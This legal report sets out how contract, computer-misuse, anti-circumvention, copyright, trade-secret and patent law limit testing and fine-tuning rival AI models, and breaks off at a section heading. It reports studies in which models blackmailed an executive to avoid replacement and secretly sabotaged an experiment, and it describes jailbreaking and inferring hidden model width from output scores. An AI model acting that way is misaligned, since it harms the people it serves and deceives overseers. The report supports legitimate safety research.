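# Legal limits on studying and fine-tuning competitors' AI models for safety research

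## What studying a rival's AI model involves and which laws apply

AI developers, universities and independent evaluators regularly test AI models owned by others to check for themselves whether a model will help with a crime, deceive its user or work against the people it serves. Whether the law allows such a study depends mostly on what the researcher does to the model. As of 4 December 2026, no country has a single research exemption that covers all of this work. Contract law, computer-misuse law, the ban on circumventing technical protections, copyright, trade-secret law and patent law apply separately, so a study that complies with some of them can still violate another.

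A rival model is one whose owner competes with the researcher or the researcher's employer. Competition worsens the researcher's legal position in at least two ways. Some terms of service specifically restrict competitors, and some US criminal provisions apply only when a person acts for commercial gain, or carry heavier penalties in that case.

### How a researcher reaches a model

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Companies keep the weights of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on their own servers. Customers send text and receive answers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run it on their own hardware, usually under a licence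 with conditions.

The difference determines what a researcher can find out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI advice on decisions, could only infer the constraints on GPT and Claude from their answers. With Llama, it could compare the base model with the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, and attribute the differences to that training. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) also points out that when a closed model gives a refusal, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined, or the app cut off the answer.

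Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. With an open-weight model, the researcher runs the training and keeps the new weights. Some owners of closed models sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the owner runs the training. The customer can then query the altered model but never receives its weights. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the first picks up some of the second's abilities.

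Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or misbehave to find its flaws. The term comes from computer security, where, as Longpre and colleagues explain, the organisation authorises a red team to play the attacker. In AI, the term also covers outsiders who attack a released product without anyone's consent, and these unauthorised attacks cause much of the legal trouble.

### Laboratories already test one another's models

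In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on sixteen models, including nine from other companies (Fortune, 2025). Each model handled email for a fictional firm. The model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that honest options seemed unavailable. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick never did so until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. If Anthropic had tested only Claude, it could not have ruled out that the behavior was a quirk of its own training.

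*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up a year later, tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as Anthropic's own. It used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one model plays the user and simulates the target model's surroundings, and another grades the transcript. In one scenario, the target works as a research agent in an AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. The researchers had refined the scenario against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular, and they warn that twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models.

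Anthropic ran its first Petri comparison through the public API that paying customers use, and found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Readers may fairly discount a ranking in which the tester's own product comes first. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used models from OpenAI and Google alongside Claude to grade the transcripts, which reduces this concern somewhat, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for evaluators without commercial or contractual ties to the developer, and notes that they need both access to the model and the developer's permission.

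OpenAI and Anthropic arranged to evaluate each other's models in 2025. Without such an arrangement, the publication of a study of a rival's model is weak evidence about the law, because the owner's terms may have allowed the study or the owner may not have acted on a breach.

### Seven things a researcher might do

Different legal questions attach to each of the following acts, and a single study often combines several.

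1. Ordinary querying and benchmarking. The researcher sends a set of prompts and scores the replies, to learn how often a model misbehaves. *AM-Bench* (2026) put ten frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, through 35 scenarios. Average misalignment rates ran from near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no two models failed in the same pattern. A laboratory that tests only its own model therefore learns little about the others.

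2. Trying to defeat safeguards. The researcher looks for prompts that get past a model's refusals or the filters around it (jailbreaking), in order to find the holes before a malicious user does. Outside researchers have found some of them in languages for which training data is scarce. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

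3. Hosted fine-tuning. This lets a researcher see how new training data changes the behaviour of a closed model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested ways of cleaning training data by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on differently edited versions of one set of conversations and then auditing each result 1,500 times. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more concerning, the untouched model scored 2.82, the model trained on the unfiltered data 2.95, and the model trained on data cleaned by the paper's own method 2.91. The paper claims only that its method beats throwing away half the data (3.04), which is about as much as those numbers will bear.

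4. Fine-tuning downloaded weights. A typical purpose is to measure how little extra training removes a model's refusals. The answer matters because anyone else who downloads the file can do the same, and the owner cannot recall the copies.

5. Training another model on outputs. A safety researcher might do this to see whether a bad habit, such as flattering the user, passes from teacher to student. A competitor can use the same technique to copy abilities cheaply, and some bills against unauthorised distillation call it model extraction.

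6. Inferring hidden parameters. Developers often withhold a model's architecture and size. A researcher may want to check a developer's claims about them, or to show the developer how much its API gives away. For each next word (strictly, each token) a typical model computes a list of scores, one for every entry in its vocabulary, by multiplying an internal vector of width *h* by a fixed matrix. A table of many such lists therefore has rank at most *h*, however large the vocabulary. An outsider who can collect enough complete lists can usually work out *h*, a number the owner may never have published.

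7. Publishing the results. Publication lets other people repeat the test and tells users and regulators what to expect. It is also where researchers are least sure of the norms. Longpre and colleagues describe people who show their findings only to a small circle of close contacts because nobody has told them whether they may release the working attack.

### Six bodies of law

Contract law enforces the promises a user makes by accepting a provider's terms of service, or a downloader makes by accepting a licence. Normally only the other party to the contract can sue, either for damages or for an order to stop. In practice, the usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared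 the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", a category that often includes breaching guardrails and getting round bans.

Computer-misuse law prohibits using a computer without permission or exceeding the access one has been given. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA); the UK has the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The CFAA covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including some outside the United States, so an AI company's servers qualify. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and obtaining information without authorisation carries up to one year in prison for a first offence, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. The company can also sue, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.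 The cost of investigating the intrusion counts towards those losses, which makes the threshold easier to meet.

The anti-circumvention rule in Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids bypassing, without the copyright owner's authority, a technical measure that controls access to a copyright work. Anyone injured by a violation can sue and may choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a study that runs thousands of attacks could become expensive if a court counted each one. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from it, so a university and a rival laboratory that ran the same test would face different risks.

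Copyright protects original expression, including program code, against copying and adaptation. Whether it protects model weights is unsettled. A copyright owner can claim either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits or statutory damages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* states that a court may also order the destruction of infringing copies, so a researcher could lose a fine-tuned model. Some infringement is also a crime.

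Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model are an obvious candidate. A person violates the law by acquiring the secret through improper means, or by using or disclosing it in breach of a duty. The owner can seek an injunction and damages, and US prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets as a crime.

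Patent law gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, which may be a method of training a model. A researcher who uses a patented method infringes even if they developed it independently. The patent owner can seek damages and an injunction, but patent infringement is not a crime in the US.

A question mark in the table means the act raises a question under that body of law, not that it is unlawful. The table applies to researchers who use their own valid accounts. Using a false account or getting around a ban would add a computer-misuse question to any row that involves a closed model.

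| Act | Contract | Computer misuse | Anti-circumvention | Copyright | Trade secrets | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary querying and benchmarking | ? | | | | | |
| Trying to defeat safeguards | ? | ? | ? | | | |
| Hosted fine-tuning | ? | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | ? | | | ? | | ? |
| Training another model on outputs | ? | | | ? | ? | ? |
| Inferring hidden parameters | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | |
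| Publishing the results | ? | | ? | ? | ? | |

Contract issues appear in every row of the table, so any check of a planned study starts with them. Patent questions arise mainly when the researcher runs the training, because on a hosted service the owner is running its own methods. Publication raises an anti-circumvention question because section 1201 separately forbids offering the public a tool designed primarily to get past an access control. Publishing working attack code comes closer to that than reporting failure rates, which falls well short of it. Hosted fine-tuning that aims to remove safeguards belongs in two rows.

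### What a research exemption exempts

People who ask about "the research exemption" usually mean one of two different rules. One is the experimental-use exemption in patent law, which covers research on the invention itself. British and German law, for instance, let people experiment on the subject matter of a patent without a licence. Under those laws, someone may run a patented training method to find out how it works or whether it works as claimed, but using the method as a tool in another project is much harder to defend. US courts recognise only a very narrow version of this exemption.

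In copyright law, the research exceptions concern copying. The EU and UK exceptions for text and data mining let people copy works for automated analysis if they already have lawful access to them. The United States has no such exception and relies on fair use, which courts judge case by case. Legislators wrote the mining exceptions with books, articles and web pages in mind, and it is uncertain how the exceptions apply to AI, even when it is trained on those works. *PETLP* (2025) recounts that the German court in LAION v. Kneschke distinguished building a dataset from training a model on it, and expressly declined to rule on the training. A researcher who fine-tunes downloaded weights may therefore have a defence to a patent claim but not to a copyright claim, or the reverse.

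Neither rule automatically cancels a contract. An exemption means an act does not infringe the owner's patent or copyright, but a promise not to do that act is a separate duty, and breaking it is a breach of contract. Similarly, anyone may photograph a house from the street, but a person who promised the owner not to can still owe damages for doing so.

A legislature can override such promises, but it must do so explicitly. Article 7 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes contract terms unenforceable where they conflict with the text and data mining exception for research organisations, but not where they conflict with the general mining exception. The UK similarly protects mining for non-commercial research. In the United States, the argument against enforcing such promises relies on pre-emption, in which federal law displaces a state-law claim such as breach of contract.

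The DMCA's exemptions for encryption research and security testing apply only if the act breaks no other law. Both specifically mention the CFAA, so a CFAA violation also removes the DMCA defence. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues drafted for AI companies to adopt therefore contains separate promises to bring no DMCA claim, to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive the terms of service that would forbid it. A company that made all three promises would give up only its own civil claims, and prosecutors could still bring charges.

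## What terms of service forbid and whether courts would enforce them

A provider's terms of service may prohibit a study that no statute restricts. These prohibitions are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to predict whether a court would enforce them against a researcher.

### What the terms prohibit

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collects the clauses that developers use against competitors. The table lists some of those clauses alongside OpenAI's terms. Developers revise their terms often, and the Anthropic, Google and Meta rows show earlier versions. A researcher therefore needs to check the version in force when the study runs and keep a copy. The entries on "platform abuse" come from a November 2025 comparison by Davidson and colleagues, which found the same prohibition at xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

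| Terms and date | Building competing models | Extraction and reverse engineering | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | No using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | No reverse engineering, unless the law overrides the ban; no automated extraction of data or output | Prohibited |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | The same, apart from a "Permitted Exception" | No reverse engineering; no extraction except as the service permits | Prohibited |
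| Anthropic, consumer (May 2024) | No using the service to develop competing products or services, including by training AI models | No scraping or harvesting except as the terms permit | "Platform abuse" prohibited (November 2025) |
| Google, Gemini API (February 2025) | No using the service to develop competing models | No reverse engineering, extracting or replicating any component, including the weights | "Platform abuse" prohibited (November 2025) |
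| Meta, Llama licences | Llama 2 (July 2023): no using the model or its output to improve other language models. Llama 3.1 (July 2024): ban lifted | Anyone can download the weights | Llama 3.2 (September 2024): no circumventing or removing safety measures |

The competition clauses differ in how much of a rival's safety work they cover. OpenAI restricts what a customer does with output. Anthropic's 2024 wording covered use of the service itself, so a competitor could arguably breach it by running tests that helped its own product, even if no output went into a training set. Microsoft's July 2024 terms, which Henderson and Lemley also quote, were broader still and prohibited using its AI services, or data from them, to improve any other AI service "directly or indirectly".

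None of these clauses mentions safety research. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated document that appears to be older than the 2025 agreement, make two exceptions to the ban on competing models. A customer may use output to build a classifier (a model that sorts data into categories) if it does not share the classifier, and may use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Neither exception depends on the customer's purpose. OpenAI's *Education Terms* repeat the ban, so it also applies to university accounts.

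The bans on reverse engineering matter most to people who want to work out a model's hidden parameters from its answers. The older OpenAI document named "model extraction or stealing attacks." The 2026 consumer terms prohibit attempting to discover a model's underlying components, which would cover calculating a model's internal width, as described earlier. OpenAI has also used its terms to stop people from seeing a model's hidden reasoning. Henderson and Lemley recount that in 2024 it threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing the steps it works through before it answers. Safety researchers have good reason to want those steps, because they may show that a model reached a harmless answer through worrying reasoning.

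OpenAI's consumer and business terms differ most on automation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT for individuals in most of the world, prohibit extracting output automatically. Using a script to feed 5,000 test questions into an ordinary ChatGPT account therefore breaches the contract, whatever the questions are about. The business agreement, which covers the API, allows extraction by the means the service provides, so sending the same questions through the API is ordinary use. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate consumer terms, and some national laws there void contract terms that US courts might enforce.

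Neither OpenAI document includes a ban on publishing benchmarks in its list of restrictions. By contrast, Cohere's policy for its open-weight model Aya Expanse prohibited generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, and gave benchmarking products or services as an example. OpenAI's business agreement does have a "No Publicity" clause, which bars either party from using the other's name on its website or in its marketing, or making a public statement about their relationship, without written permission. Read literally, this would stop a customer from naming OpenAI in a blog post about test results. The heading suggests that the drafters had endorsements in mind, and a court could well read the clause that way, but a company's lawyers will notice the literal wording.

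### What an owner can do about a breach

A model's owner can close a user's account immediately, without going to court. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend consumers who breach its terms or whose use could harm anyone, and they can appeal only to its support team. Under its business agreement, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice before suspending a customer, and it must give the customer thirty days to fix a breach before terminating the agreement over it. Termination can cost the customer money even without a lawsuit, because any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due immediately.

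In the best-known case of one laboratory cutting off another, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API, WIRED reported in August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools in breach of its terms. According to WIRED's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, which both companies described as standard industry practice. OpenAI called the loss of access disappointing.

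That statement is useful evidence that a leading developer accepts safety testing by a rival, but it is weak protection. Anthropic made it to a reporter about one customer, and it left Anthropic to decide which tests count as safety evaluation. The terms also do not separate safety testing from product development, and the testing WIRED described mixed the two. A company that checks how a rival's model handles a prompt about self-harm learns about safety and also about how to improve its own product.

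Damages are a more remote risk. Under the business agreement, OpenAI could claim indirect losses such as lost profits for a breach of its restrictions, but neither side's total liability may exceed what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. This cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a team that read the restrictions, discussed them and went ahead anyway acted wilfully. The consumer terms cap only OpenAI's liability, so a researcher who uses a personal account has no contractual limit on damages.

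OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, including claims for damages. The two versions of the terms that list exceptions let either party ask a court for an injunction to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. OpenAI could use an injunction to stop the testing without having to quantify its losses. If the researcher has been opening new accounts to get around a ban, an injunction could also add the threat of contempt of court.

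A researcher cannot assume a study is permitted because the model's owner has ignored similar ones for years. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, failing to enforce a provision does not waive the company's right to enforce it later.

### The argument that many of these terms are unenforceable

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think courts would refuse to enforce many of these clauses. When they published in 2025, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect developers have not done so because their legal case is weak.

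Henderson and Lemley argue that an AI developer probably owns no copyright in its model's weights or outputs. An automated process sets the weights, with no human author choosing their values, and companies such as OpenAI assign to the user whatever rights they have in the output. If the developer did own the copyright, it could license the weights and outputs on conditions and sue for infringement when a user broke those conditions. Without copyright, it is left mainly with a claim for breach of contract.

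A contract requires agreement, so US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which the user must click to accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a website. Many sign-up pages fall between the two, with a notice beside the button that continuing means accepting the terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had scraped Facebook and Instagram, because the company could collect public posts without logging in. Henderson and Lemley concede that developers can easily get users to agree to their terms, and a researcher with an API account will rarely be able to avoid the contract by claiming not to have agreed to it. Someone who downloads a collection of outputs that another user posted online has a much better argument, because they have not agreed to any terms.

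Whether courts would enforce these terms depends mostly on pre-emption. Section 301(a) of the US Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include the rights to copy a work and to make new works from it. Lawyers call this express pre-emption. Courts usually ask whether a state-law claim, such as breach of contract, requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. Express pre-emption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left facts and ideas free for anyone to use, and that would be pointless if a website could restrict their use by posting terms.

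A second form, conflict pre-emption, displaces state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Henderson and Lemley think both forms threaten a ban on training with outputs. A developer that claims no copyright in an answer would be asking a court to stop a customer from copying the answer and making something new from it, which is almost exactly what a copyright owner would ask for.

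Henderson and Lemley add that a company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are warier when it agrees to deal only if the customer does not compete. They note that California, whose law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, voids noncompete agreements as a matter of public policy. This is of limited help to a rival company because the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should assess whether restraints between businesses are reasonable, instead of voiding them automatically.

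Finally, a developer with a valid contract would still have to prove a loss. Henderson and Lemley expect this to be difficult for a company that disclaims ownership of its outputs. They also see a tactical reason for developers not to sue. The same companies are defending lawsuits over the web pages they copied to train their models, and a ruling that terms of service bind everyone who copies from a website would help the websites.

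### How courts have treated similar contracts

The case that most favours developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled telephone directories into a database and sold it cheaply to consumers under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Telephone listings are facts, and the court assumed ProCD had no copyright in them, but it enforced the licence anyway. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that copyright restrains everyone, whereas a contract restrains only the people who agree to it, so a contract right is not equivalent to copyright. On this view, the agreement supplies the extra element, and copyright law will almost never displace a contract. Many courts have followed the decision.

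*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) extended this reasoning to reverse engineering. Harold Bowers sold add-on software for a computer-aided design program under a licence that prohibited taking it apart to see how it worked. Baystate, a competitor, did so and released a similar product. The Federal Circuit upheld the contract claim, on which a jury had awarded about $3.8 million. The award shows that a company can prove losses from such a breach, at least when it loses sales to a product built from its own. Judge Dyk dissented, objecting that a seller could remove the public's fair-use rights by putting a standard-form licence in the box. But in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit had refused to apply a Louisiana statute that enforced licence terms against decompiling software, so the law on such bans remains divided.

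Two more recent decisions favour pre-emption. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics, so Genius could not sue for infringement. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced the contract claim because Genius wanted to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think a developer objecting to distillation is in nearly the same situation. However, the decision was a summary order, so later panels of that court need not follow it.

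*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) goes further. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. X sued for breach of contract and on other state-law grounds. Judge Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, found that the claims conflicted with the Copyright Act. X's users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, so X was claiming a power to exclude others that it did not have. Enforcing the terms would also have prevented Bright Data from arguing fair use, and would have let X control material, such as usernames and like counts, that copyright leaves free for public use.

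Henderson and Lemley believe that a ban on training with outputs fails on each of these points, and the comparison is strong. Developers tell users that they own the output but restrict its use, and they rely on fair use for their own training while denying it to their customers. But a ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts, and parts of the opinion would help a developer that sued a rival laboratory. Judge Alsup stressed that X had imposed standard terms on hundreds of millions of people, and contrasted this with a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties. An enterprise agreement between two AI companies looks more like the negotiated contract. Later that year the court let X pursue an amended claim that Bright Data's scraping had caused server failures and slowed the site, so pre-emption may not protect a researcher whose automated tests overload a service.

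OpenAI's consumer terms require any dispute that reaches a court to be heard in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In 2017 the legal scholar Guy Rub counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that generally refuse to find contracts pre-empted, but Henderson and Lemley now list it as "perhaps" among those that reject *ProCD*. It is therefore unclear which approach would govern a suit there, and an arbitrator's ruling on a claim for damages would set no precedent.

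The pre-emption argument is also weakest for the kind of research that developers most often restrict. A ban on training with outputs resembles copyright because it restricts copying, but a ban on bypassing safeguards restricts what a person does to a running service, even if they keep none of its outputs. Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms, such as bans on generating malicious code, to survive more often than bans on competition. On their reasoning, a laboratory that distils a rival's model for profit has a better defence to a contract claim than a university team that jailbreaks the same model to report a flaw, which is probably the opposite of what policymakers concerned about safety would want.

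### Clauses against publishing reviews

A contract that prohibits publishing test results raises a different problem, because it restrains speech about a product. The leading US example involved the security company Network Associates. Its software carried a notice whose "rules and regulations" barred customers from publishing reviews or disclosing benchmark results without the company's consent. The company invoked the notice against the magazine *Network World*, which had published an unfavourable comparison of firewalls. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the language.

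The court found the notice deceptive because the phrase "rules and regulations" could lead customers to believe that the law, and not just the seller, prohibited reviews. This ruling is narrower than researchers suggest when they cite the case, as they sometimes do, as if it voided all bans on benchmarking. A developer that put a plainly worded ban in its contract would not face the same objection. The case also depended on a public official who was willing to sue, which a researcher who receives a threatening letter cannot count on.

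In 2016, Congress gave individual reviewers firmer protection through the Consumer Review Fairness Act. The Act voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from reviewing or assessing a product, and it expressly covers assessments of performance. A person who publishes failure rates from a personal account has a good argument under this law. But the Act protects only individuals who are parties to form contracts, so a company that signed a business agreement probably falls outside it. The Act also protects what reviewers communicate, and does not permit them to bypass a safeguard to gather material for a review.

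### Why unenforceable terms still matter

Few researchers will learn whether a court would have enforced the clause that worried them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that 51% required arbitration and 47% ruled out class actions. An earlier survey of online terms in other industries found higher figures, 66% and 65%. The overwhelming majority of generative AI providers also reserved the right to change their terms at any time. The paper covered clauses on copyright, disputes and unilateral changes, so it does not measure how common bans on competition or safety testing are.

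Newman and Sawicki warn that such clauses can slow the development of the law. Courts clarify doubtful rules by deciding cases, so a rule stays unclear when a dispute goes to a private arbitrator or a user never raises it. Declaring a term void is not enough either, because earlier research they cite found that void terms can still deter people, which gives companies a reason to keep them in contracts. They therefore propose penalties, in some circumstances, for companies that fill their terms with one-sided clauses.

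Their reasoning also applies to the clauses that affect safety research, with one qualification. A consumer who wrongly believes that an arbitration clause is binding loses a right to sue, but a researcher who believes that a ban on jailbreaking is binding may be right. Even if the clause is void, the model's owner can still close the account, so knowing the law would remove only part of the deterrent. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers whose results they disliked by accusing them of distilling the model. Such an accusation is easy to make, and a university would have to spend a lot on lawyers to answer it.

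### A worked example

Suppose a company whose chatbot competes with OpenAI's wants to know whether OpenAI's model handles conversations about self-harm better than its own. Its safety team opens an OpenAI API account under the May 2025 business agreement and sends 2,000 prompts. OpenAI's model answers 98% of them safely, and the company's own model answers 91% safely. The team publishes both figures and then uses what it learned to improve the company's safeguards.

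Sending ordinary prompts carries little risk of breaching the agreement, because the team is using the API as OpenAI intended and the agreement's restrictions do not include a ban on benchmarking. Jailbreak prompts are riskier, because OpenAI prohibits customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations". The team could reduce its exposure by testing the jailbreaks in a separate study, so that a dispute over them does not affect the work on ordinary prompts.

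Publishing the article may conflict with the "No Publicity" clause, because the article names OpenAI on a competitor's website and may reveal that the company is an OpenAI customer. The team can reasonably answer that it is reporting facts about a product and claiming no endorsement. It can strengthen that answer by leaving out OpenAI's logo and keeping the figures out of its advertising.

The improvement to the company's own safeguards is the hardest part to assess, because it depends on what the team does with the answers:

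- It might read the scores, see that its own model fails on prompts written in slang, and write new training examples itself. OpenAI could say that the team used output to develop a competing model. The more natural reading is that the team used output to measure something, and then developed its model from other material.
- It might train a filter on OpenAI's answers so that the filter recognises a safe reply. The filter is a classifier, and the older OpenAI terms allowed those if the customer did not distribute them or make them commercially available. A filter inside a paid chatbot is at best a doubtful fit.
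- It might fine-tune its chatbot on the 1,960 safe answers. This is the conduct that the clause most clearly prohibits, and the company would have to rely on the pre-emption argument.

Even the first of these would be questionable under Anthropic's 2024 wording, which restricted using the service to develop a competing product. Microsoft's ban on indirect improvement would probably have covered it.

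OpenAI would most likely suspend the account or do nothing. It would struggle to claim damages over the first version of the study, because any loss of customers who read accurate figures and left would be caused by the figures, and the agreement does not prohibit publishing them. Even if the claim succeeded, damages would normally be capped at a year's API fees. If the team had fine-tuned on the answers, OpenAI could argue that the breach was wilful and that the cap did not apply, and it would have a better case for an injunction. A court order to withdraw the published figures is much less likely, because US courts are very reluctant to suppress accurate speech. Losing the account would hurt the team mainly when OpenAI released its next model, because the team could no longer run the same 2,000 prompts to see whether the answers had become safer or worse.

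## Testing safeguards under computer-misuse and anti-circumvention law

A researcher who breaches a provider's terms by testing its safeguards usually risks only losing their account, but could be prosecuted if sending a forbidden prompt also counts as unauthorised access. In the United States, sending one probably does not count, as long as the researcher uses their own working account. A researcher whom the provider has already banned is in a weaker legal position, and UK law gives prosecutors more scope to bring a case.

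### Unauthorised access in the United States

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's (CFAA) ban on exceeding authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had permission to look up number plates in a law-enforcement database. He looked one up for money, against his department's rules, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA. The Court reversed the conviction 6–3. Justice Barrett wrote that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Their reasons for looking do not matter. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, and pointed out that under the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be committing a crime.

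A researcher with a paid API account has permission to send prompts. If the model's owner forbids some kinds of prompt, that looks like a rule about how to use the access, much like the rule Van Buren broke. The text a model generates after a successful jailbreak also isn't much like a file in a locked folder, since it didn't exist until the researcher asked for it.

Some tests reach stored information. If a researcher persuades a company's AI agent to open another customer's records, those records are off limits even if the researcher only wants to demonstrate the flaw. A model's hidden instructions are a harder case. In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether a contract can too. No appellate court appears to have applied *Van Buren* to a prompt that gets a model to drop a refusal.

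*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) is the case people most often cite for a right to collect data from a website against its owner's wishes. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop and blocked its traffic. The Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably does not cover pages that anyone can open without a password. That holding would help a researcher who tests a chatbot that needs no login, but most closed models require an account. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, in part through contractors who used fake profiles, and hiQ ended up with a $500,000 judgment against it.

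*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) matters more for a researcher whose account an AI company has closed. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place, and it accessed Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit said that breaching a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures violated the Act by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stay out. An AI company could make the same argument against a researcher it has banned by name and told in writing that permission has ended.

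*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the case closest to safety research. A group of academics planned to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex by creating fictional job seekers and employers, which the websites' terms prohibited. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. Judge John Bates dismissed the case as moot without deciding the constitutional question, because he concluded that breaching a website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA's access provisions. *Van Buren* supports his reading, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

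### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges against people doing good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that class of machines or services, or of the people who use them. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

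The department also said it would not charge people with exceeding authorised access merely because they had breached a contract or terms of service. Its announcement gave the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites, which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* academics had planned.

The Justice Department's policy on prosecutions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an instruction to its own lawyers. It gives defendants no enforceable rights, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws. California's law, for example, punishes people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data without permission. An AI company can also bring a civil claim under the CFAA regardless of what federal prosecutors decide.

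Another weakness of the 2022 policy is the word "security". A chatbot that shows one user another user's messages has a security flaw, but a model that rates identical CVs differently according to the applicant's name may not, because nobody has broken into anything and the software is running as designed. In April 2024, the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office about a copyright exemption for security research (quoted in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024). It said the exemption might be too narrow for research outside "security" concerns and recommended covering good-faith research into bias and other harmful outputs. The 2022 policy borrowed its definition of research from that exemption, so the same doubt applies to it.

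Under the policy, the research must look for a security flaw or vulnerability. A researcher can cite the policy's reference to safety, but that reference concerns how the results must be used.

### What counts as circumvention

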